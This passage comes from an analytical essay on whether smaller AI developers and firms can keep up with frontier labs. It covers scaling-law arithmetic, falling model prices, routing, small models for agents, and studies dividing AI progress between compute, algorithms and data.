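| 5 | 580 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
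| 10 | 340,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

The richer developer removes about 34 percent of its remaining reducible error each year, and the fixed-budget developer removes 19 percent. The gap in loss between them peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. By then the richer developer has so little reducible error left that removing a third of it barely changes the loss, while the fixed-budget developer still has plenty to remove. The gap then closes because both approach the same minimum loss.

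The date of the peak depends on when the fixed budget was enough for a frontier model, not on the budget's size. At the historical growth rate of training costs, $3.4 million, roughly the rental value of the compute used to train Trinity Large, was enough in about 2020. A developer who kept spending that much would have seen the gap peak in 2023 or 2024. The exponent matters more, and with the smaller one that Kaplan and colleagues found, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

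The later rows of the table are unrealistic, since by year 20 the richer developer would be spending about as much as the world produces in a year. If spending grew more slowly, the gap would close sooner, so the conclusion still holds. The assumption that both sides share all progress in methods is more questionable, since the leaders keep many of their methods secret.

Gundlach and colleagues also consider someone who only uses models and pays a fixed price per token. They take the slowest of several estimates of how fast prices fall, which still lets this user run a model nine times larger each year for the same money. A model ten times larger normally takes a hundred times more compute to train, so the user catches up much faster than the fixed-budget developer and can soon afford the best model available. Somebody else has to train that model, so the argument supports renting or adapting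 models at least as much as it supports building them.

The researchers found that on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved much closer to the best models at any price. But when they used parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small and large models seemed to stay constant or widen, and they called the data inconclusive.

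### A small gap in loss can be a large gap in ability

After ten years the gap in loss has fallen by more than half from its peak, but the fixed-budget model has seven times as much reducible error as its rival, as the last column of the table shows. Whether customers notice the difference depends on what they use the model for.

Suppose a task has many steps, and a mistake in any one ruins it. A model that fails on 2 percent of steps has an even chance of completing a task of 34 steps, and one that fails on 1 percent has an even chance at 69. If their error rates fall to 0.2 and 0.05 percent, those lengths rise to about 350 and 1,390 steps. The difference in error rates has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.15, but the difference in length has grown from 35 steps to over 1,000. This is too simple, because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but it shows how both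 trends can come from the same models.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, turns this into a general rule. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the share of test questions answered correctly, the fixed-budget model eventually catches up. On a measure without a ceiling, it catches up only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by just 0.69 when compute is squared. The length of task that a model can complete has no ceiling and appears to grow much faster than that, so the leader's advantage in task length keeps growing.

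Fogelson and colleagues give an example using figures from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Length here means how long the task takes people. They assume that this length doubles every seven months for frontier models and that a fixed-budget model follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed, starting from GPT-4. With their constants, the frontier's lead in success rate on four-hour tasks falls from 32 percentage points at the start of 2030 to 3 points at the start of 2035. Over the same period, the task length at 50 percent success grows from about 8 to 220 hours for the fixed-budget model and from 320 to 121,000 hours for the frontier model. They call these stylised estimates, not forecasts.

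A firm that needs complaints sorted correctly can expect the leaders' advantage to fade, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. This does not apply to a firm selling an agent that completes months of engineering work unaided, at least while customers will pay for longer projects. Some markets also reward whichever firm is best, even by a small margin. A trading firm whose model spots a mispriced share slightly later than a rival's may earn nothing from it, even if the two models have nearly the same test loss.

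### The disappointments of 2025 and the gains of 2026

Reports appeared in late 2024 that larger training runs were no longer producing worthwhile gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, seemed to confirm them. The newsletter Transformer quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released months earlier. In April 2025 Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. It then postponed the release, reportedly because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and later moved on to a new family called Muse Spark.

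These cases are weaker evidence than they appeared. The scaling law predicts a modest improvement from a much larger pre-training run. A single run can also go wrong because of its data or engineering, and the practitioner's essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) cautions against assuming that a bigger model will be better. GPT-4.5 also had to compete with models trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It showed that more pre-training alone was no longer the best use of additional spending, but it did not show that scaling had stopped working.

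Models then improved a great deal in 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 so that its capabilities could be assessed. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyberattack capabilities. AI systems also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

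These gains most weaken the claim that present methods lack something essential, at least in the form Marcus gave it, because a model cannot memorise a proof that nobody has written. They also weaken predictions that shortages would stop progress by the middle of the decade, but they are not evidence against later shortages.

Anthropic now spends about ninety times as much on compute each year as it did in 2023, and even under a steep power law, ninety times the compute would cut the reducible error by more than half. Much of the spending goes on serving customers, and methods have also improved, so the gains in language models since 2023 do not show that returns per dollar have stopped falling.

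Sutskever's version of the missing-ability claim is harder to judge, because he allowed that models would keep improving, and a model that solves a famous problem may still need far more examples than a person to learn a new job. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, object that believers in scaling predict new abilities without saying which ones will appear or when, so no result can prove them wrong. The same objection applies to a critic who says that something is missing without saying what. A fair test would be to give people and successive generations of models the same few examples from an unfamiliar job and see whether the difference in how well they learn it shrinks.

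## The view that most firms do not need the frontier

People who hold the third view accept that a few developers will keep the best models, but they don't think this determines what a smaller firm should do, because most of the firm's tasks need only a certain level of ability. A model that can prove theorems may sort complaints no better than a much cheaper one. When several models can do a job, the firm can choose among them on cost, speed and control, and each year it has more models to choose from, at lower prices.

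Few tasks have a sharp threshold, since a better model usually makes slightly fewer mistakes. But a firm can work out when the difference stops being worth paying for. If the cheaper model succeeds in a share p₁ of cases, the better one in a share p₂, and each failure costs r to put right, the better model is worth at most this much more per case:

(p₂ − p₁) × r

Suppose two models succeed 97 and 99 percent of the time. If a wrongly sorted complaint costs $2 to redirect, the better model is worth an extra 4 cents per complaint. If a missed clause in a contract costs $5,000, the better model is worth an extra $100 per contract, and using even an expensive model to read a contract costs far less than that. The threshold argument therefore works best for frequent tasks on which mistakes are cheap or easy to catch.

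Arthur Mensch and Nathan Lambert both defend versions of this view, and both have an interest in it. Mensch runs Mistral, a French developer that releases open-weight models and sells businesses help in adapting them. Lambert helped build the Olmo open models at the Allen Institute for AI, which he has since left, and writes Interconnects, a newsletter on open models with paying subscribers. In *What comes next with open models*, he argues that small open models could take over repetitive business tasks and be "10X faster and 100X cheaper". He wants them to be almost absurdly specific, so that a closed frontier agent can use them as tools. He concedes that closed models are still better at most things and expects their lead to grow. He advises firms to move only routine work off frontier models.

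### How fast the price of a given ability falls

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that reached fixed scores on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 scored 33 percent in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens, and in December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 scored 53 percent at 12 cents. For other scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

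A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run each model through a whole test, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. For a fixed score, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the estimate was 4.7, but it rests on so few models that the data are also compatible with no fall.

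The cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year in the top band of scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A firm whose task has only just become possible can therefore expect its cost to fall steeply, and has more to gain from waiting than a firm whose task was already cheap.

More recent estimates of the price decline are lower. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to most models through one connection. It found that the price per token fell by 71 percent a year, or about 3.45-fold, between February 2024 and October 2026, with ability, speed and other features held constant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the price of the cheapest model of GPT-4's class fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year. Prices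 can also rise, as when DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026.

Firms do not get these savings automatically, because sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on the market. In Zhang and colleagues' data, list prices changed in only 3.5 percent of weekly observations, and the prices of existing models, weighted by use, rose by about 11 percent a year. Nearly all of the fall in prices came from new models. To benefit, a firm has to keep switching models and check each time that the new one still handles the firm's own cases. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to whether it will. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which estimates the fall at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

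### One task over three years

Suppose a large publisher wants a model to read 100,000 contracts a year and list the rights and dates in each. The first model that does this well enough costs $1 per contract, or $100,000 a year. The table gives the yearly bill if the publisher always moves to the cheapest adequate model and the price falls at one of the measured rates.

| Source of the rate | Price divided each year by | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
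|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest band of science scores | 1.7 | $59,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, price per token | 3.45 | $29,000 | $8,400 | $2,400 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions overall | 5.3 | $19,000 | $3,600 | $670 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, competition mathematics | 11.7 | $8,500 | $730 | $62 |

The results after three years differ by a factor of more than 300, so such rates are too uncertain for a precise budget. But at three of the four rates, the bill becomes trivial for a large publisher. Most of the saving also comes early. If the bill falls by a factor of 5.3 each year, the publisher saves $81,000 in the first year and less than $3,000 in the third.

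By then staff time matters far more than the price of the model. If an employee who costs $40 an hour spends three minutes checking each contract, checking costs $200,000 a year, twice the model's original bill. A better model that let the publisher safely halve the checking would be worth $100,000 a year, even if an adequate one were free. Falling prices make it cheap to reach the threshold, but the publisher may still gain by going beyond it.

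### Routing requests to the cheapest adequate model

A firm usually has both easy and hard requests, and it doesn't have to use the same model for all of them. Routing software sends each request to the cheapest model that is likely to handle it. According to *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026), companies can tell a router how much weight to give to cost, speed and performance, and which suppliers they trust with their data. In August 2026, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy the routing company OpenRouter for more than $8 billion.

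Some routers judge a request's difficulty in advance, often with a small model trained for the purpose. Others try a cheap model first, check its answer and pass the failures to a better model. The second method has an average cost per request of

c + q × C

where c is the cost of trying and checking the cheap model, C is the cost of the expensive one and q is the share of requests passed on. If the first attempt costs a twentieth as much as the expensive model and one request in five needs the second attempt, the average is 0.05 + 0.20, or a quarter of what the firm would pay to send everything to the expensive model. Routing of this kind saves money unless more than 95 percent of requests fail the first attempt.

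The check is the weak point. A program can test code, but a summary that leaves out the main point may look just like a good one. If the check misses such errors, their cost reduces what the firm saves by using a cheaper model.

The router's owner may also have a stake in which model it picks. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, describes a Google agent that chooses between Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job, so customers rely on Google to compare its own models fairly with a competitor's.

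### The case for small models

Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia go further in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They argue that small models should do most of the work in agents, which are systems where a model carries out a task by calling software tools. They call a model small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

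Their main point is that an agent uses very little of what a large model can do. It may ask the model thousands of times to pick a tool, fill in a form or extract a date, always in the same format. A small model trained only on that format may make fewer formatting errors than a general model trained on many. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, and that developers can fine-tune it in a few processor-hours.

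The paper also sets out how a firm could make the change:

1. Record the agent's calls to its current large model, and whether each task succeeded.
2. Remove personal and confidential data. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough.
3. Group similar calls to find the tasks that keep recurring.
4. Choose a small model for each task and train it on the examples, if useful by distillation from the large model.
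5. Repeat as the work changes, and keep the large model for whatever the small ones cannot do.

To support their claim that small models are capable enough, Belcak and colleagues cite examples such as Salesforce's xLAM-2, an 8-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Those large models are now old, but that matters less to a firm that needs a model good enough for a particular job than to one that needs the best model available. If GPT-4o was good enough for a job in 2024, and the job has not changed, a small model that matches it on that job is good enough too. In 2025, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

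Scaling laws predict that a large model will beat a small one of the same generation. Belcak and colleagues reply that those laws do not account for further training on a particular task, and that developers can let a small model reason for longer or split a hard problem into easy parts. They consider the question of cost unsettled. A large supplier can keep its processors busy with requests from thousands of customers, whereas a firm's specialised model may sit idle, and the firm also needs staff to run it. A model that is 20 times cheaper at full load loses that advantage if the firm uses its capacity only a twentieth of the time.

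Nvidia sells processors, so it would gain if more firms ran their own models. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, adds that open models help Nvidia avoid depending on a few large customers who might design their own chips. But researchers without that incentive could also accept a mix of small and large models. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also makes small models the default, and keeps large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and work with very long documents.

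### Customers and rivals can raise the threshold

The argument depends on the task staying the same, but people who get a better model often ask more of it. A programmer who once wanted a model to suggest the next line of code now wants an agent to build a feature. Lambert himself argues in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026) that people who rely on coding agents will always pay more for the best one, and says he would pay $2,000 a month for today's tools.

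Zhang and colleagues found in OpenRouter's records that a frontier model's share of programming use halves in nine weeks as buyers move to newer models. The share takes 22 weeks to halve in legal work and 38 weeks in health. They found no decline in translation, though some of the models they followed were still gaining translation customers. Across the marketplace, the price of a fixed level of ability fell by 71 percent a year, but the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year because they spent most of the savings on better models.

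The same study estimated how strongly buyers favour more capable models when price and other features are equal. Up to May 2025, a model one standard deviation more capable than another attracted about 21 times as much use in programming and 1.7 times as much in trivia. In the other ten categories it attracted between 4.5 and 9.3 times as much, which counts against the view that most tasks passed their threshold long ago. Estimates that include later data are much lower (about 1.5 for legal work), partly because buyers now seem to care less about capability and partly because the later records list fewer models. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch models, and firms with large systems built around one model probably switch more slowly.

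Competition can raise the model quality a firm needs even when its tasks stay the same. If a rival's customer-service agent settles claims that the firm's agent passes to a human, customers may leave, however cheap the firm's model is. Customers don't see invoice sorting, so a rival's better model matters there only if it lowers the rival's costs. But renting the best model may not give a firm a lasting advantage, because its rivals can rent it too.

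### Two success rates over 50 steps

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a task requires 50 independent steps to all go right, a model that succeeds on 99 percent of steps will complete it 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while one that succeeds on 97 percent will complete it 22 percent of the time (0.97⁵⁰).

The cheaper model might still be the better buy. If an attempt costs $5 with the better model and 50 cents with the cheaper one, and failed attempts cost nothing else, a completed task costs $8.26 with the better model and $2.29 with the cheaper one. But someone usually has to check whether each attempt worked. If each check takes $10 of staff time, a completed task costs about $25 with the better model and $48 with the cheaper one. At these model prices, the better model costs less per completed task when checking costs more than about $2 per attempt.

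Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, thinks the choice between open and closed models matters only for a narrow range of long tasks. Using METR's measurements, it concludes that both kinds of model can do tasks that take people less than eight hours, and that neither can do tasks that take more than twelve. These cutoffs are too neat, because METR measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A firm that needs 95 percent success will reach the limits of both kinds of model on much shorter tasks. The range also moves up as models improve.

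Splitting the task is a better solution. If the firm divides the 50 steps into five stages of ten, and can reliably check each stage before the next begins, the 97 percent model completes a stage on 74 percent of attempts. It needs about 68 steps on average to finish the task, compared with 229 if it restarts the whole task after every failure. Splitting suits work such as compiling a report from separate documents, where someone can check each part separately. It helps much less with a change to a large program if a mistake in step 12 appears only when the whole program runs.

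## How much of the progress comes from compute

If better models come mainly from more compute, a developer with a small budget falls behind however good its staff are. If they come mainly from better methods and data, its prospects depend on how quickly those spread. Estimates of compute's share of the progress range from about half to more than nine tenths. Some of this disagreement comes from poor data, and some comes from researchers asking different questions. Compute explains far more of why the best models improved than of why a given level of ability became cheaper to reach.

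### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading developers have methods of their own that get more out of the same compute. For each model they took its score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for lucky guesses, and estimated its training compute by the usual rule of thumb. They then fitted this equation:

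log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

A score of 80 percent means odds of 80 to 20, or 4, and log-odds of about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. The period effect covers improvements that all developers shared from one period to the next, across three periods of nine months to a year each. The developer effect measures how much better one company's models do than others of the same date and compute, and the remainder is specific to each model.

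Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. That would raise a score of 30 percent to 49 percent, or a score of 80 percent to 90 percent. Dividing another effect by 0.79 and raising ten to that power gives the multiple of compute that would have the same effect. The effect for the last period is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so shared progress since the first period raised scores as much as using about 7.5 times the compute would.

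The researchers divided up the credit using a Shapley decomposition, a technique from game theory. It adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, developer and period effects together explained 21 percent, and the other 47 percent was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share was 45 percent.

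The figure of about a third probably understates how much compute matters for models that developers train separately. Much of the sample consists of variants on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, where 770 entries shared 211 base models. When a variant's own data was unknown, Mertens and colleagues gave it the token count of its base model. Two variants of the same base model then have the same recorded compute, so compute cannot explain any difference between their scores.

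### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

The result is very different for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77 percent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88 percent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. These shares depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, and the study breaks down the gain as follows.

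| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 |
| Specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (parts differ slightly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two models, while shared progress accounted for a factor of 7.5. Both affect the score through their logarithms. A 5,000-fold increase is 3.7 tenfold steps and a 7.5-fold increase is just under 0.9 of a step, so compute contributed about four times as much, even though its factor is more than 600 times as large. The extra compute alone would have raised the score from 30 to 89 percent, and shared progress alone would have raised it from 30 to 46 percent.

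This result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's compute, though, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the rental prices used earlier for Grok 4, that would cost around $10 billion, twice what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on all research compute in 2024. If OpenAI had spent its entire 2024 budget for final runs, about $500 million, on GPT-4.5, it would have bought roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The increase over Llama 2 would then be about 240-fold and would account for 1.9 of the 2.5 points. Compute would still be the largest factor by far, but it would explain about three quarters of the gain instead of more than 100%.

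Because these estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The top model was then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2 percent, and they again found that compute contributed most. But their figure for its compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches a count of all 671 billion of its parameters. Only 37 billion are active for each token, and counting just those gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times Llama 2's compute. At 0.79 per tenfold step, that fourfold increase accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. A proper correction would refit the equation with active parameters, which might also change the 0.79. Until someone does that, it is safer to apply the figure of 80 to 90 percent to GPT-4.5, an unusually large model for its time, than to every model near the frontier.

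Methods also account for more of the progress in the results for large models alone. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, and the period effect was 0.80. By the same conversion, shared progress was equivalent to about 50 times the compute for these models, instead of 7.5 times. The sample is small and the standard errors are large, but this suggests that a single average hides considerable variation between models.

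### What developers achieve with the same compute

The study did find that some companies used compute more efficiently than others, mostly in smaller models. Microsoft and Nvidia got as much from their compute as a baseline group of small developers would have got from about 61 times more. DeepSeek's factor was only 2.3, perhaps because of the way the study counted its parameters. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The published coefficients imply a factor of about 23 for 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, compared with 6 for Google and 5 for Meta. So a company can be efficient without a large budget or a famous laboratory, though 01.AI was better funded than most start-ups.

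Individual models varied nearly as much. After allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On a test of competition mathematics the ratio was 186, probably because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics. A developer's reputation is therefore a weak guide for a firm choosing an open-weight model.

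Methods also did much to reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. Google's Flan-UL2 passed 15 percent on MMLU-Pro with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was about 8,000-fold.

These savings leave out some of the compute used. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining what remained on about 94 billion tokens, and the 50-fold figure counts only the retraining. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text, and the compute used to generate that text is also left out. The omitted compute matters to anyone who wants to train the first model at a new level of ability, but not to a firm that can download such a model.

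### Why the largest improvements needed scale

The best-known estimate of progress in methods covers a longer period, from 2012 to 2023. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured how well 231 models from those years predicted standard texts. They adjusted the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues so that each parameter and each token became more effective every year. The compute needed for a fixed loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which would amount to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which is slightly under two thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. A Shapley analysis attributed 60 to 95 percent of the progress to compute.

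Nobody had observed a 22,000-fold gain, and Ho and colleagues warned against trusting the extrapolation too far. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions could have produced it. They ran ablations, experiments that take one improvement out of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. Most changes since 2017 cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains since the LSTM, the main design before the transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because several solved the same problems.

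Some improvements were too hard to test, so the researchers took figures from earlier work: 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better data and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Combined with the improvements they did test, these make a 76-fold gain, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that the largest gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that reducible error fell as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern transformers. With those exponents, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. An advantage of less than ten at the smallest scales therefore becomes one of hundreds at the scale of 2023's notable models, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They reconstruct the total at that scale from three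 parts:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two parts make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the balance of size and data with Chinchilla, and this balance also matters more as models grow. A 6.5-fold gap from the older estimate remains, and the researchers suggest that better data, many small inventions or errors in their exponents might explain it.

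The total of 3,360 rests on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight processors. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. LSTMs might also have done better if anyone had spent years tuning them at large scale, as people did with transformers. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is better supported than the exact total, because it shows up within the range of the experiments.

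If Gundlach and colleagues are right, compute and methods do not have separate shares that add up to the total. The transformer would have helped much less without larger training runs, and those runs would have achieved less with LSTMs. Ho and colleagues' method attributes most of this joint gain to the passage of time, while Gundlach and colleagues think much of it should be attributed to compute.

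The choice of baseline can even make efficiency appear to improve when it doesn't. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers, because the researchers assume a constant 2-fold advantage over those. The 63 percent reflects only the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, which grows with scale. Someone who used it to forecast next year's gains would wrongly expect new inventions, when the gains would come from a design introduced in 2017.

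Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. That is true if "small" means 10¹⁶ FLOP, the scale of a student's experiment. But Arcee used 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Trinity Large, a hundred times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3,360-fold gain, so it got the full benefit of the transformer. It also used a mixture of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates that this design gives a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP or a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and that the gain grows with scale. A small developer working at Arcee's scale is at a disadvantage only if the next important idea helps at 10²⁶ FLOP but not at 10²⁴. Such an idea would also be harder for it to discover, because a test at the scale it can afford would make the idea look useless.

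### Estimates from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

More recent estimates of progress disagree widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It uses three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone, and attributes the rest of the gain at the frontier to better methods and data. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with about 0.3 coming from methods and data and about 0.25, a little under half, from compute. However, the three Llama generations give different answers, and the gain from methods and data could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

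Other analyses look only at followers. One, which Epoch AI includes in a review of the evidence, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given score on an index of ten tests. Across different scores, that compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. At the other extreme, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, retrained small models with each year's public methods and data and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year.

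| Estimate | Models | What it compares | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 recipes | Small models retrained with each year's public methods and data | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Gains from known inventions, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.8-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro scores, shared progress only | about 3.5-fold |
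| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly 2023–2025 | Many tests, best models at each date | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Catching up | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model to reach a score already achieved | 16- to 60-fold |

(The figure for Mertens and colleagues spreads their 7.5-fold gain over the 19 or so months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last. Nearly all of it came by the second period, so the yearly rate may suggest more regularity than there was.)

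The highest and lowest figures are compatible. Loss on a fixed text hardly reflects post-training, which matters a great deal for test scores. Data chosen to resemble a test raises the score on that test more than general ability, so estimates from benchmarks can be too high. A developer trying to match a leader's score also has advantages the leader lacked. It knows the score is possible, can often read how it was reached, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs.

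The answer also depends on whether compute means only training or includes running the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later, with about a tenth of the training compute. That fits an efficiency gain of 16-fold or more a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering. It cost about as much per token as the older one but wrote many more tokens, so part of the saving in training shifted to customers, who paid more to use it.

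The estimates for catching up are also the least reliable. Some lines are based on only two or three models, and the yearly rates at different scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Anson Ho, who wrote the review for Epoch AI and led two of the studies in the table, personally puts the rate at about 10-fold a year including post-training, as a best guess with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. He also accepts the criticism that his 2024 paper assumed all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

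### Better data

A rate of 10-fold a year, sustained over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, would make a million-fold gain in efficiency. Ho points out in the same review that the two models' designs don't differ enough to account for that, so something other than design must have produced much of the gain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it came from training data. Developers used to train on web pages with little selection, but they now filter their text heavily, add synthetic text and choose material close to the tasks they want the model to do.

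Patel and Han tested this by combining seven years of published model designs, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2, with seven years of public text collections. They trained each combination from scratch, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. At that budget, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and updating the design improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Making both changes was equivalent to about 15 times the compute, or a factor of 1.57 a year for six years. That is much less than the 44 times you get by multiplying the two separate gains, so the two kinds of improvement partly substitute for each other.

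That helps smaller developers, because anyone can download the text collections in the experiment. But the advantage may shrink as models get larger. Patel and Han suggest that a small model's training text has to be chosen carefully because the model can hold so little, whereas a large model can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves too little text for a very large run. Forethought cites a paper that found that the benefit of filtering falls as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also think their method undervalues model design, which mainly kept very large training runs from breaking down rather than saving compute.

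Other kinds of data are expensive. Surge AI, which supplies human-written training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. A study that measures only parameters and tokens attributes the gains from this spending to better methods. A smaller firm cannot match such a budget outside its own field.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

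The largest gap in all these studies is reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because their data did not show how much compute these models use when they reason. When the researchers included them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. One would expect this even if the reasoning models' gains came entirely from compute, because gains from uncounted compute would be mistaken for gains from better methods.

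OpenAI is the clearest case. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, its gains came from post-training and from using more compute for reinforcement learning, with no increase in pre-training compute. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues found that a forecast based on the trend up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated frontier models over the next year, probably because developers adopted reasoning models so quickly. Some of that extra progress surely came from a better method, since nobody had trained models this way at such a scale before, and some came from using compute in a new way.

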